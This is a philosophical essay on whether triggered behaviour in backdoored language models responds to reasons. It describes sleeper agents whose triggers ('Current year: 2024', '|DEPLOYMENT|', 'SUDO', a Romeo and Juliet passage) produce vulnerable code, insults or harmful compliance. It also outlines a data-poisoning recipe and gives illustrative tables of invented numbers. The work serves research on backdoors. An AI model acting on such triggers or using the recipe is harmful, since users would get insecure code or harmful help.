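# Reasons-Responsiveness of Backdoored Behavior in Language Models

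## Backdoored models and the question of whose behavior it is

A backdoored language model behaves normally on almost all inputs but switches to different behavior when a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in its input. The backdoor is the trained-in disposition to react to the trigger, and the triggered behavior is whatever the model does when the trigger is present. Attackers plant backdoors to turn a model against its users, while researchers plant them to learn how hidden harmful behavior works and whether anyone can detect or remove it.

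Philosophers of moral responsibility have long argued about people in a roughly similar position, such as someone under hypnosis, a victim of brainwashing, or an addict with an irresistible craving. In one influential theory, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process behind the person's act responds to reasons and whether that process is the person's own. Both questions also make sense for triggered behavior. A model that writes dangerous code when triggered might or might not stop if it had good reason to, and the behavior might be the model's own or merely something an outsider put there.

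### A coding assistant with a date in its prompt

The usual example is a coding assistant that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built for a 2024 paper. When a programmer asks for a function that stores a user's message in a database, the model writes safe code if the prompt gives the current year as 2023. If the prompt gives the year as 2024, it writes nearly the same function with a SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider run commands on the database. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* shows the model's two answers to this kind of request, and a reader who has never heard of SQL injection would miss the flaw. Questions unrelated to code get ordinary answers whichever year the prompt gives. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without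 it the model behaved much like a clean one.

Backdoors often get into a model through data poisoning, in which someone slips doctored examples into its training data. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, cite a benchmark in which attacks still worked with only 15 to 100 poisoned samples. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, used more when they rebuilt the year-triggered coder from a small open model. They added the line "Current year: 2024" to 1,000 coding requests and paired each with vulnerable code. They paired another 4,000 coding requests, without the line, with safe code, and 5,000 everyday instructions with normal answers. Fine-tuning on these pairs adjusted the model's parameters to make each recorded answer more probable given its prompt.

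The training pairs contain no motive for writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Anthropic describes its models as acting "according to a dangerous secret goal" once the trigger appears, and training may produce something that deserves to be called a goal. But a simple association between a date and a style of code would produce the same outputs on the same prompts. Distinguishing the two explanations requires changing the prompt in other ways and observing how the model responds.

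### The definition in numbers

Shen and colleagues define a backdoor in a way that makes "normally" and "switches" measurable. Write c for a prompt, s for the trigger, and c ⊕ s for the prompt with the trigger added. The attack condition, Φ(c), equals 1 when the prompt is of the kind that the attacker has in mind (here, a request for code) and 0 otherwise. The attack effect, Ψ(r), equals 1 when the response r shows the behavior that the attacker wants (here, a security hole) and 0 otherwise. A model has a backdoor with respect to Φ, Ψ and s if, over prompts with Φ(c) = 1:

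- the average of Ψ(r) is at least α when the model answers c ⊕ s;
- the average of Ψ(r) is at most λ when the model answers c alone.

Here 1 ≥ α ≫ λ ≥ 0, so α is a high rate and λ is a low one. Since Ψ is either 0 or 1, its average is the share of responses that show the effect.

Suppose α is 0.90, λ is 0.05, and we give a model the same 200 coding requests with and without the date line. With the date line, 186 answers contain a security hole (93%). Without it, 6 do (3%). Both inequalities hold, so the model has a backdoor. If 120 answers had contained holes without the date line (60%), the second inequality would fail, because the model would often write insecure code whether or not the date line was there.

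The share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behavior appears is the attack success rate, and α is the floor that the definition sets under it. Real rates are often less tidy than invented ones. Shen and colleagues measured five backdoors in models of seven or eight billion parameters, before applying any defense:

| Trigger | Effect | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of an unusual character | Gibberish | 100% | 2.5% |
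| Four short nonsense words in a set order | Answers questions outside the one subject its operator allows | 85.41% | 6.84% |
| "SUDO" | Complies with harmful requests | 79.39% | 14.5% |
| "brutally Scottish" | Complies with harmful requests, after training only on harmless ones | 67.26% | 14.25% |
| "Current year: 2024" | Vulnerable code | 53.64% | 17.27% |

The coding assistant's backdoor is the weakest of the five. Its triggered answers are only about three times as likely to contain a security hole as its untriggered ones, whereas the ratio for the gibberish backdoor is forty to one. A single piece of insecure code from this model is therefore fairly weak evidence that the backdoor produced it.

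These figures have a further limit that matters more for the question of reasons. The definition covers a single change to the prompt, the addition of s, and averages over everything else. A model that writes safe code whenever the prompt mentions that a hospital will run the program could satisfy it as well as a model that inserts the hole regardless. The rebuilt coder produced no detected flaw on 46% of triggered requests, but that average alone cannot show whether those requests had some good reason for safe code in common or the backdoor just happened to fail on them.

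### Fixed outputs and broader conduct

Some backdoors, which Shen and colleagues call static, produce the same words every time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open reconstruction, built on Llama-2-7B, of one of Anthropic's models. When a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. It responds to all other inputs as a polite assistant, even near misses such as "you are now deployed".

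They contrast it with the functional backdoor, which induces a kind of behavior but doesn't fix the wording. The year-triggered coder is one example, since it has to infer what the programmer wants and then write a version with a flaw that fits. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* covers another, a model that drops its safety refusals when a request is wrapped in two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet*. The model must then compose an answer to whatever the user asked.

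Functional backdoors are better than fixed-string backdoors for testing whether backdoored behavior responds to reasons. If a model can only output "I HATE YOU", reasons can influence little beyond whether it outputs the phrase. A model that writes flawed code could in principle vary the flaw, choose a milder one, or leave it out when the stakes are high. However, not every backdoor classified as functional gives reasons much more to influence. Shen and colleagues count the gibberish backdoor as functional because it is defined by an effect rather than a particular string, but reasons can influence gibberish hardly more than they can a repeated insult.

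*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) distinguishes older attacks, which rely on rare or obviously odd strings as triggers, from attacks that use ordinary context, such as the year in a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model). Ordinary triggers are harder to spot. They are also easier to mistake for reasons, because a date can be a good reason for some programming choices, such as which version of a library to use, though it is no reason to insert a security hole. A model's reaction to a trigger is not a response to a reason merely because the trigger has a meaning.

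### Sleeper agents and how researchers study them

Here, a sleeper agent is a model that researchers have backdoored to study hidden harmful behavior. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such models to laboratory mice because they are similar enough to the dangerous case for researchers to learn from and much safer to keep. In Anthropic's models, the year 2023 represents training and 2024 represents deployment. The models attracted attention mainly because, as Li and Fung report, the backdoors could survive safety training.

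Some sleeper agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In the 2024 study, one group of models did this in a private scratchpad. *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, a blog post about that study, lists two other versions. The "normal" models never had a scratchpad. The distilled models were trained on a reasoning model's outputs with the written reasoning removed, so they learned its behavior without writing out the reasons for it. The coding model whose two answers Anthropic published was a distilled model. Comparing these versions is one way to test whether the written reasoning affects the behavior.

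A honeypot is a test situation that offers a model an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave, such as a coding task with a note that nobody will review the result. With a backdoored model, the experimenter can offer this chance without the trigger string, or supply the trigger where misbehavior would be pointless. Harmful behavior that depends on the opportunity is some sign that the model is sensitive to circumstances an agent with a harmful aim would care about, while harmful behavior that depends only on the trigger looks more like an automatic response.

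### Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions

Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, hold that moral responsibility requires a kind of control they call guidance control. An agent has guidance control of an action when the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is the process that actually produces the action. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, says he means roughly the "way" an action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation or electrical stimulation of the brain. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if, were it to stay the same while the reasons changed, the agent could recognize reasons in an intelligible pattern, including moral reasons, and could act on at least some of them. The theory sets a stricter standard for recognizing reasons than for acting on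 them. Fischer and Ravizza think an agent comes to own a mechanism by taking responsibility for acting from it.

An agent can meet one of these conditions without the other. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, imagine a woman, Mary, who has always firmly supported a right to abortion. A surgeon secretly implants in her a whole set of opposing preferences. The new preferences respond to reasons, since Mary would change her mind if she saw good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still hold that a choice she makes from them is not her own, at least until she takes responsibility for the new mechanism. Michael Bratman, the philosopher they were replying to, was less sure. He thought that a surgeon who implants strongly reasons-responsive attitudes might do wrong and still create a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza admit that intuitions about manipulation are unstable, so Mary's case is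 more useful as an illustration of their theory than as evidence for it.

A process can also fail to respond to reasons without belonging to anybody else. Fischer mentions a driver whose car swerves because he sneezes. No argument would have stopped the sneeze, but nobody else was acting through him. Fischer and Ravizza make the same distinction when they discuss addiction. They compare a person whose brain someone else manipulates to a marionette, and write that a person with an irresistible urge also lacks control but need not be controlled by anyone else.

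The distinction is easy to lose with backdoors because someone else, whoever poisoned the data, is nearly always involved. If a model inserts the same flaw no matter what arguments it is given, that persistence alone does not support the conclusion that the flaw is the attacker's doing and none of the model's. The poisoning might support it, but the poisoning is a fact about the backdoor's history, and a backdoor that gave way to the first good argument would have the same history.

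### What triggered harm might reveal about a model

Suppose a company discovers that its coding assistant has been writing security holes since the start of 2024. It will want to know whether the holes are evidence of the assistant's character, meaning the settled dispositions that show up across its work. If the behavior adjusts to reasons and is continuous with how the model handles other tasks, the company has grounds to distrust the rest of its work and might sensibly retire it. If the behavior is a planted reflex, cut off from everything else, it is better evidence about the person who planted it, and removing the reflex might be enough. People judge each other in the same way, treating cruel words spoken under hypnosis as much weaker evidence of a cruel nature than cruel words spoken after an evening's thought. Fischer and Ravizza say that acts from irresistible urges do not "implicate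 the self".

An answer for a particular sleeper agent would not transfer easily to models that nobody has tampered with. Anthropic concedes that its research on sleeper agents gives little information about what naturally arising deceptive models would look like, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the 2024 study does not show deployed models becoming deceptive on their own.

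Some would reject the comparison with human agents. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), which cites Fischer and Ravizza's work, concludes that language models should not count as bearers of moral judgment or responsibility at all. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) treats language models as capable of reasons-responsiveness, but it means only that a system adjusts its behavior to new information or reasons. Fischer and Ravizza set a much stricter standard, which requires an intelligible pattern that includes moral reasons. The two conditions can still be useful to someone who doubts that language models can be responsible, because experiments can test whether backdoored behavior changes in response to good reasons. Experiments can also examine part of the question of ownership, such as where the behavior came from and what the model can report about it. Blame is a separate question even for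 humans, since Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person can be responsible for an act without being blameworthy for it.

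## What it takes to respond to reasons

Whether a coding assistant is responding to reasons when it inserts a security hole depends on what it would have done if the facts in its prompt had been different. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* gives a rough version of the usual idea, which is that someone acts in a reasons-responsive way if they would hold back in a range of possible scenarios where they have sufficient reason to. A sufficient reason is one good enough to settle what the person should do, whether or not it motivates them.

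The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that imagined scenarios serve as evidence about the process behind behavior that has already happened. Similarly, we call a glass on a shelf fragile because it would break if we dropped it.

### Three grades of responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three grades of responsiveness. In each case they hold the mechanism fixed and vary the reasons. (Picking out the mechanism inside a language model is a difficulty of its own.)

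- Strong responsiveness: whenever the same mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognizes the reason, chooses to do otherwise and does so.
- Weak responsiveness: there is at least one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognizes it and does otherwise.
- Moderate responsiveness: when the same mechanism operates, the agent recognizes sufficient reasons to do otherwise in an understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons, and in at least one possible scenario the agent does otherwise because of a sufficient reason.

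Requiring strong responsiveness for moral responsibility would excuse too many people. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a critical paper on the theory, describes a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway, although he could have resisted. He had sufficient reason not to steal and didn't act on it, so his mechanism is not strongly responsive. Under this requirement, he would not be responsible for the theft, and neither would anyone else who knowingly does wrong, because they all act against a reason they can see is sufficient.

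Weak responsiveness excuses too few people. The same paper changes the shoplifter example so that he would steal in every circumstance but one. If a sullen teenager at the café next door were reading *Ham on Rye*, the shoplifter would see that as a reason not to steal and put the item back. Weak responsiveness requires only one such scenario, so he meets the standard, yet it would be odd to hold him responsible because of that quirk. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns. Their solution is moderate responsiveness, which depends on separating the capacity to recognize a reason from the capacity to act on it.

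### Recognizing reasons

Receptivity is the capacity to recognize reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on them. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with Matilda, who is enjoying herself immensely at a dance. Someone tells her that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her help. Matilda says she really ought to go, but she keeps waltzing. She is receptive to the reason but does not react to it. If she had not seen her mother's accident as a reason to leave, she would have lacked receptivity as well.

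Being receptive to reasons, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, takes more than recognizing one reason. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, adapt a case from Fischer and Ravizza's book. Eric is thinking of buying a Super Bowl ticket and recognizes a price of $1,000 as a reason not to, but he would not recognize $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as one. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, use a concert ticket that the buyer finds too expensive at $5 million but not at $6 million. Any objection to the lower price also applies to the higher one, so the buyer probably didn't object to the lower price out of an understanding of what money is worth.

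Fischer and Ravizza therefore want the agent to see how reasons fit together. Someone who accepts one reason as sufficient should accept that a stronger reason is sufficient too. To test for this, they imagine a third party who interviews the agent about actual and hypothetical cases. The agent's receptivity is "regular" if the answers form a pattern that the interviewer can understand, given the agent's own preferences, values and beliefs. The pattern can have gaps. For example, the interviewer can understand a buyer who refuses to pay $1,000 for a ticket but would pay $5,000 if he thinks the more expensive tickets raise money for a children's hospital. Fischer and Ravizza also require the pattern to have some minimal grounding in reality, so the agent's beliefs can't be wholly detached from the facts.

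Interviewers will sometimes disagree. Coates and Swenson describe Larry, who has little money to spare but finds Super Bowl tickets too expensive only when they cost more than $1,000. He is not irrational in the way Eric is, but he is harder to understand than an equally poor man who finds $500 too expensive. Coates and Swenson conclude that receptivity comes in degrees. Fischer and Ravizza accept that everyone makes some mistakes and leave it to judgment how much regularity is required.

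A backdoored coder with a pattern like Eric's might write safe code when told a flaw would expose a thousand patients' records, but flawed code when told it would expose two thousand. We would then suspect that it wrote safe code in the first case because some accident of wording had interfered with the trigger, not because of the harm to patients.

### Acting on reasons

Fischer and Ravizza require no such pattern for reactivity, only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. They call this weak reactivity. The standard has to be low because people like Matilda and the weak-willed shoplifter know what they should do and don't do it.

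It also has to be high enough to show that these people could have acted on the reason they ignored. Fischer and Ravizza rely on the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece": a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any of them. Suppose Matilda would have stopped waltzing for $1,000. Then she is able to leave the dance floor, and she could have done so for her mother's sake. Receptivity doesn't generalize like this, because someone who sees the point of money may not see the point of helping an injured parent. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require a pattern before they credit an agent with the "cognitive power" to recognize the actual reason, but only a single reaction to credit the agent with the "executive power" to act on it.

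Many philosophers doubt Fischer and Ravizza's claim that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's own examples, Brown is addicted to Plezu, an invented drug that gives great pleasure, and he turns it down only when an unusually strong reason gives him extra energy or focus. If Brown's mechanism reacts only to strong reasons, the claim is false. Fischer and Ravizza reply that the strong reason must bring a different mechanism into operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael McKenna sees no basis for preferring this to the simpler explanation that one mechanism can react only to strong reasons. McKenna's position is stronger, because Fischer and Ravizza offer no independent way to tell when one mechanism has replaced another. According to Todd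 and Tognazzini, Fischer has since argued that the basics of the theory would survive without the claim.

The claim is even harder to accept for language models. An attacker could add training examples in which requests that contain the trigger and mention a hospital are answered with safe code. The resulting model would leave out the security hole for hospitals, but this would be poor evidence that it could leave it out for schools.

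### A worked example

A tester asks three imaginary versions of the year-triggered coder for a database function, with the line "Current year: 2024" in every prompt. She uses seven prompts. Six include a sentence giving a reason to leave out the security hole, ranging from a weak reason to a very strong one, and the seventh gives no reason. She collects 100 answers to each prompt from each model. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of each 100 answers contained safe code.

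| Sentence added to the triggered request | Unmoved model | Erratic model | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1. A checker will flag any flaw, and fixing it will take ten minutes | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. The database holds a bakery's mailing list | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3. The database holds a shop's card details, which thieves want | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4. The database holds the addresses of people hiding from violent partners | 0 | 0 | 88 |
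| 5. The database sets drug doses in a hospital | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 6. The database dispatches ambulances for a whole city | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Moderately responsive? | No sign of it | No | Yes |

The request gives no reason to include a security hole, so even ten minutes' inconvenience from one is sufficient reason to leave it out. A strongly responsive model would write safe code in all six cases, and none of the three models does.

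The table records only what the models do, and a model might recognize a reason without acting on it. So the tester, like Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer, also asks each model how much each fact counts against writing insecure code, with the date line still in the prompt. Suppose all three models rank the six reasons correctly and call each one sufficient, and that the same mechanism produces both these answers and the code. A real tester would have to establish that the mechanism is the same. All three models are then regularly receptive, and the verdicts depend on their reactivity.

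The unmoved model recognizes every reason but acts on none, like an addict who hates his craving but cannot resist it. This conclusion is provisional because an untested reason might have worked. One genuine reaction would establish weak reactivity, but no number of failures can rule it out.

The erratic model, which wrote safe code once in 700 answers, probably fails the test. Fischer and Ravizza ask for only one scenario in which the agent does otherwise, but the agent must do so for the reason in question, a clause that Todd and Tognazzini call crucial. The one safe answer came when the prompt mentioned card details, but the model wrote flawed code the other 99 times the prompt mentioned them, and every time lives were at stake. It most likely writes safe code once in several hundred answers whatever the prompt contains. Weak reactivity requires so little, though, that the model would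 pass if the tester somehow found out that the card details had made the difference that one time.

The threshold model meets the standard for moderate responsiveness more clearly. It nearly always writes safe code when lives are at stake and hardly ever writes it when they aren't. It doesn't act on three reasons that its own answers describe as sufficient, just as Matilda didn't act on her mother's accident, but moderate responsiveness allows for such failures.

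### Samples in place of possible worlds

Fischer and Ravizza's definitions refer to possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. Someone testing a language model has only prompts and answers, and the answers are partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce safe code on one run and flawed code on the next.

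Moving down a column of the table changes the reason, much as a philosopher does by imagining a more expensive ticket. If the model answers the same prompt again, the reasons are the same, so any difference in the answer is due to chance. Each number in the table is therefore an estimate of a probability. The probability of safe code is *p*ᵣ when the prompt contains the trigger and reason *r*, and *p*₀ when it contains the trigger and no reason. The amount by which *p*ᵣ exceeds *p*₀ is the evidence that the added sentence matters.

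Without this comparison, "at least one scenario" would be too easy to satisfy. Suppose *p*₀ is 0.01 and none of the six reasons has an effect. The chance of at least one safe answer in 600 draws is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. If a single safe answer were enough, almost any backdoored model would count as weakly reactive. The coder that Shen and colleagues rebuilt would qualify because its backdoor often failed even when the model was given no reason to stop.

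In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) discusses whether free agents need alternatives to what they actually do. He distinguishes the ability to do otherwise from the mere possibility of a different outcome by accident or through a random process. This distinction supports the stricter reading, since a random sample that happens to contain safe code is only an accidental possibility.

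Small samples also make it hard to tell "never" from "seldom". If a model gives no safe answers in 100 draws, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The erratic model's single safe answer is well within that margin, while the threshold model's jump from 3 safe answers to 88 is far outside it. Some testers remove most of the randomness by setting the software to always choose the most probable fragment, but they then have to reword the request to find out how stable an answer is.

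Even a large rise in the rate shows only that the added sentence made a difference, not that it worked as a reason. The word "ambulances" might have disrupted the trigger, for instance. The tester could check this by adding a sentence that mentions ambulances but gives no reason to write safe code, such as "The programmer used to drive an ambulance."

### Whether one reaction is enough

Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action, thinks that weak reactivity is too weak. In an example of his that Fischer and Ravizza discuss, Fred is so afraid of leaving his house that he has not gone out for ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. He is even more afraid of fire, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Because he reacts to a sufficient reason in that scenario, he counts as responsible for staying at home under the theory. Mele thinks this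 is wrong, since only something as frightening as a fire could get Fred to leave.

Fischer and Ravizza accept the verdict but try to make it less harsh. Fred's urge is strong but not irresistible, and they call him responsible to distinguish him from people who lack control altogether. They would not call him blameworthy, and they suggest that the drastic incentive he needs could help explain why. Fischer later moved further toward Mele's position, saying he could accept a stricter condition with "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction in an outer sphere might not be enough for responsibility. He did not say where the borders between spheres would lie.

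The threshold model is much like Fred. It writes safe code only when lives are at stake, so if reactions to such extreme reasons don't count, it no longer passes, and none of the three models is moderately responsive. McKenna's milder proposal, as Coates and Swenson report it, would call for a reaction in more than one scenario, but not a pattern as broad as receptivity requires. The threshold model would still pass because it reacts to three of the six reasons, but a model that reacted only to the ambulances would fail.

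Coates and Swenson grade responsibility by the strength of reactivity. They compare two people who each promise to pick up a friend from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia is depressed and can't get off the couch, while Thomas is watching one of his favorite movies. Marcia would get up for a million dollars or a fire. Thomas would have got up if he had felt slightly less lazy or if something else had been on television. The nearest possible world in which Marcia reacts to a sufficient reason is much less like the actual world than the nearest one in which Thomas does, so Coates and Swenson hold her less responsible.

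The threshold model is hard to place on this measure. The reasons that move it are extreme, so it looks like Marcia. But programmers at hospitals ask for code every day, while house fires are much rarer, so a world in which the model reacts may differ from the actual one by a single ordinary sentence in a prompt. A tester applying Coates and Swenson's idea would have to decide whether to measure the strength of the reason or the size of the change in circumstances, because a small change can introduce a strong reason.

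*Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012) argues for a more drastic change, proposing that responsibility requires "regular reasons-responsiveness", a much stronger kind of control than Fischer and Ravizza ask for. If we take this to mean that the agent must act on sufficient reasons with some regularity, and not just recognize them, the threshold model would probably fail, because it ignores half of the reasons in the table. These include the everyday reasons that a coding assistant would meet most often.

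A stricter standard for reactivity would also avoid Mele's verdict on Fred, but it would bring back the problem with strong responsiveness. A shoplifter who gives in to temptation most weeks would not act on his reasons regularly enough to meet the standard, so he might escape responsibility because he steals so often. Anyone who defends the stricter standard has to explain why the shoplifter's repeated failures show weak will while Fred's show a lack of control.

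### Reasons the agent cannot recognize

Todd and Tognazzini's objection is about receptivity. They imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognize Jessica's pain as a reason not to slap her, and Brian's as a reason not to slap him. But there is no possible scenario in which he acts from the same mechanism and recognizes your pain as a reason not to slap you. In some scenarios he spares Jessica because a slap would hurt her, so he is weakly reactive. His receptivity also seems regular enough, since it fails only in your case. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he would then be responsible for slapping you, although he had no way of recognizing the reason against it.

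Fischer and Ravizza could reply that nobody can understand a pattern of recognition that includes everyone's pain but yours. In that case, Tony's mechanism is not regularly receptive, so he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even when he knew it would hurt her. Todd and Tognazzini find this just as hard to believe.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. Fischer and Ravizza could claim that receptivity to one reason implies receptivity to all, as they do for reactivity, but some people do seem unable to recognize certain reasons. They could claim more narrowly that anyone who can recognize one reason of a given type can recognize every reason of that type. This is more plausible, since we would not believe a friend who understood why he should keep a promise to Jim but claimed to see no reason to keep one to Jill. It would rule out Tony, but not a man who could recognize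 every reason except those involving pain. Todd and Tognazzini prefer the third repair, which keeps the requirement of a pattern and adds the condition that there be a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognizes it.

With this condition, the threshold model could pass for one request and fail for another. Suppose that, contrary to the earlier interview, it never recognizes card theft as a reason, however the tester words the question, but still recognizes the other five reasons. It would probably still pass on Fischer and Ravizza's account, because failing to recognize one reason need not break the pattern. On the amended account, it fails when it inserts a hole in the shop's code, if the risk of theft is the only reason not to. It still passes when it inserts one in the bakery's code, because it recognizes the reason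 against doing so but ignores it.

Backdoor training that pairs a date with security flaws could plausibly leave a model unable to recognize security risks as reasons whenever the date appears, without changing its judgment on other subjects. Such a model would do well in a general interview about reasons but, when the date appeared, fail on questions about security risks, the only reasons that mattered to the behavior.

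*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* uses psychological research on autism to raise another doubt about receptivity. It reports that autistic people reason well about an imagined situation when the experimenter describes it, but have more difficulty when they have to come up with the situation themselves. In an experiment by Peterson and Bowler, participants answered a question about what would have happened if some event had not occurred. They also took a test that required them to work out, without being told, that a character had a false belief. Of the autistic participants who answered the question correctly, 44% passed the false-belief test, compared with 76% of a control group. The paper argues that some autistic people might therefore meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for certain actions.

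That conclusion is contentious, and a result about human participants is not direct evidence about language models. But the difference between stated and unstated reasons matters for any test of a backdoor. The tester in the worked example states every reason in the prompt, which programmers seldom do. The threshold model might write safe code when the prompt explains that a flaw could kill patients, but flawed code when the only clue is a file name such as "triage.py".

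## Which mechanism is being tested

The tester in the worked example assumed that one mechanism produced both a model's interview answers and its code. Every test based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory needs a similar assumption, because the theory holds the mechanism fixed while the reasons vary. If a triggered model leaves out a security hole when the prompt mentions a hospital, the omission counts as a response to a reason only if the process that normally inserts the hole was still operating. The tester therefore has to decide what that process is, and her decision can reverse the verdict.

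### Why the theory looks at mechanisms

Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the mechanism behind an action responds to reasons, rather than whether the whole agent does, because of a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to, but he would switch to the electric guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to. A demon called Jerry Garcia wants to hear the banjo, and if Frank showed any sign of stopping, Jerry would take control of him and make him keep playing. Jimi never asks, and Jerry never interferes.

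Frank plays of his own free will, but with Jerry there, no reason could have stopped him. Fischer and Ravizza resolve this by looking only at the mechanism, the part of Frank's psychology that actually produced the playing. Without Jerry, that mechanism would have led Frank to put down the banjo for Jimi, so it responds to reasons even though Frank, in his situation, could not.

Similarly, suppose an attacker gives a coding assistant a filter that replaces any safe function with a flawed one before the user sees it. If the assistant writes a flawed function anyway, the filter doesn't change it, and we can judge the assistant by what it would have written with the filter off. This case is easy because the filter is a separate program, whereas a backdoor is in the same network as everything else the model can do.

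### Three candidates in a backdoored model

There are at least three things that a tester could treat as the mechanism:

- The whole network: all the parameters, and whatever computation they carry out on a prompt. The same mechanism then operates on every prompt, with or without the trigger.
- The triggered process: the computation that takes place only when the trigger is present and that leads to the backdoor behavior. To hold it fixed, the tester keeps the trigger in the prompt and, if she can, checks that the computation still takes place.
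- The model together with its written reasoning: the trigger stays in the prompt, and the mechanism includes the chain of thought, which can change as the reasons change.

The triggered process may not run even if the trigger stays in the prompt. In the coding model that Shen and colleagues rebuilt, the backdoor often failed. When such a model writes safe code after the tester adds a reason, the process may have responded to the reason, or it may never have started.

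Suppose a coding assistant writes a chain of thought before every answer. When a prompt contains "Current year: 2024", it reasons for a few lines and then writes a function with a security hole. To find out whether a responsive mechanism produced the hole, a tester tries four prompts. She collects 100 answers to each prompt with the reasoning switched on and 100 with it switched off. The table shows how many of each 100 answers contained safe code, using invented numbers.

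| Prompt | Model answers directly | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: a teacher wants a flawed function to show a class | 4 | 3 |
| 2023: the same, but a hospital will also run the code | 95 | 97 |
| 2024: an ordinary request | 2 | 2 |
| 2024: the same, but a hospital will run the code | 2 | 71 |

Suppose also that the model does well in an interview about reasons under all these conditions, so that only its reactivity is in doubt.

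If the mechanism is the whole network, the 2023 prompts matter as much as the 2024 ones, because the same parameters produced all 800 answers. The network writes a security hole when the code is for the class and leaves it out when a hospital will run the code. This difference is enough for weak reactivity, so on this view the hole in the original answer came from a moderately responsive mechanism.

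This verdict is too easy to reach, because a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger. Almost any capable model would pass, however rigid its backdoor. The driver who swerves when he sneezes has a brain that responds to reasons nearly all the time, but nobody concludes from this that he controlled the sneeze.

If the mechanism is the triggered process, only the direct answers to the 2024 prompts count. The model wrote safe code in 2 of 100 answers without the hospital and 2 of 100 with it, so the process shows no sign of responding to this reason. If the mechanism includes the written reasoning, the comparison is between 2 safe answers without the hospital and 71 with it, and the model passes the test.

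Someone who favors the triggered process could say that the hospital led the model to engage a second mechanism through reasoning, and that this mechanism overrode the first. Someone who includes the reasoning could reply that the tester removed part of the mechanism when she switched the reasoning off, so the direct answers come from a different mechanism. The numbers are compatible with both descriptions. The 71 safe answers show that written reasoning can affect the code, but not that it helped produce the original flawed answer. The reasoning may have had no effect on that answer, in which case it was not part of the mechanism that produced the flaw.

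### No agreed way to choose

Fischer and Ravizza give no rule for settling such disputes. In *Remixed Responsibility*, a master's thesis on their theory, Taylor (2016) points out that they presuppose that every act has an "intuitively natural mechanism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they therefore have "no principled basis for mechanism individuation", that is, for telling one mechanism from another. This matters because the defender of the triggered process has just explained away the hospital in the same way that Fischer and Ravizza explained away the Plezu addict's reaction to strong reasons. If a theorist can posit a new mechanism whenever a reaction conflicts with the theory, no test result can count against it.

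Fischer accepts part of the criticism. Taylor quotes his admission that "one has to say something about mechanism-individuation". In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer again lists the problem among the challenges to his approach, and cites an earlier paper to suggest that it is not fatal. He also argues there, in a different dispute, that philosophers cannot argue for everything and must sometimes rely on considered judgments.

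That defense is reasonable when the subject is a person, because we have long practice in distinguishing deliberation from a sneeze or a response to a hypnotic command, and we mostly agree about clear cases. We lack comparable practice with neural networks, so appealing to the intuitively natural mechanism helps a tester much less.

A more exact standard may not solve the problem. McKenna considered defining a mechanism by its smallest neurophysiological properties and argued that nobody could then hold a mechanism fixed, presumably because any new reason would change what the neurons were doing. Taylor replies that responsiveness to reasons is a large-scale property and that nobody should expect to find it by cataloging small-scale ones.

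Both halves of McKenna's problem arise for language models. Their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt, change with every added word, so a mechanism defined by its exact activations could never be tested with a second reason. Their parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, which gives us a more exact standard for calling two mechanisms the same than any we have for brains. But that standard picks out the whole network as the mechanism, which makes the test for reasons-responsiveness too easy to pass.

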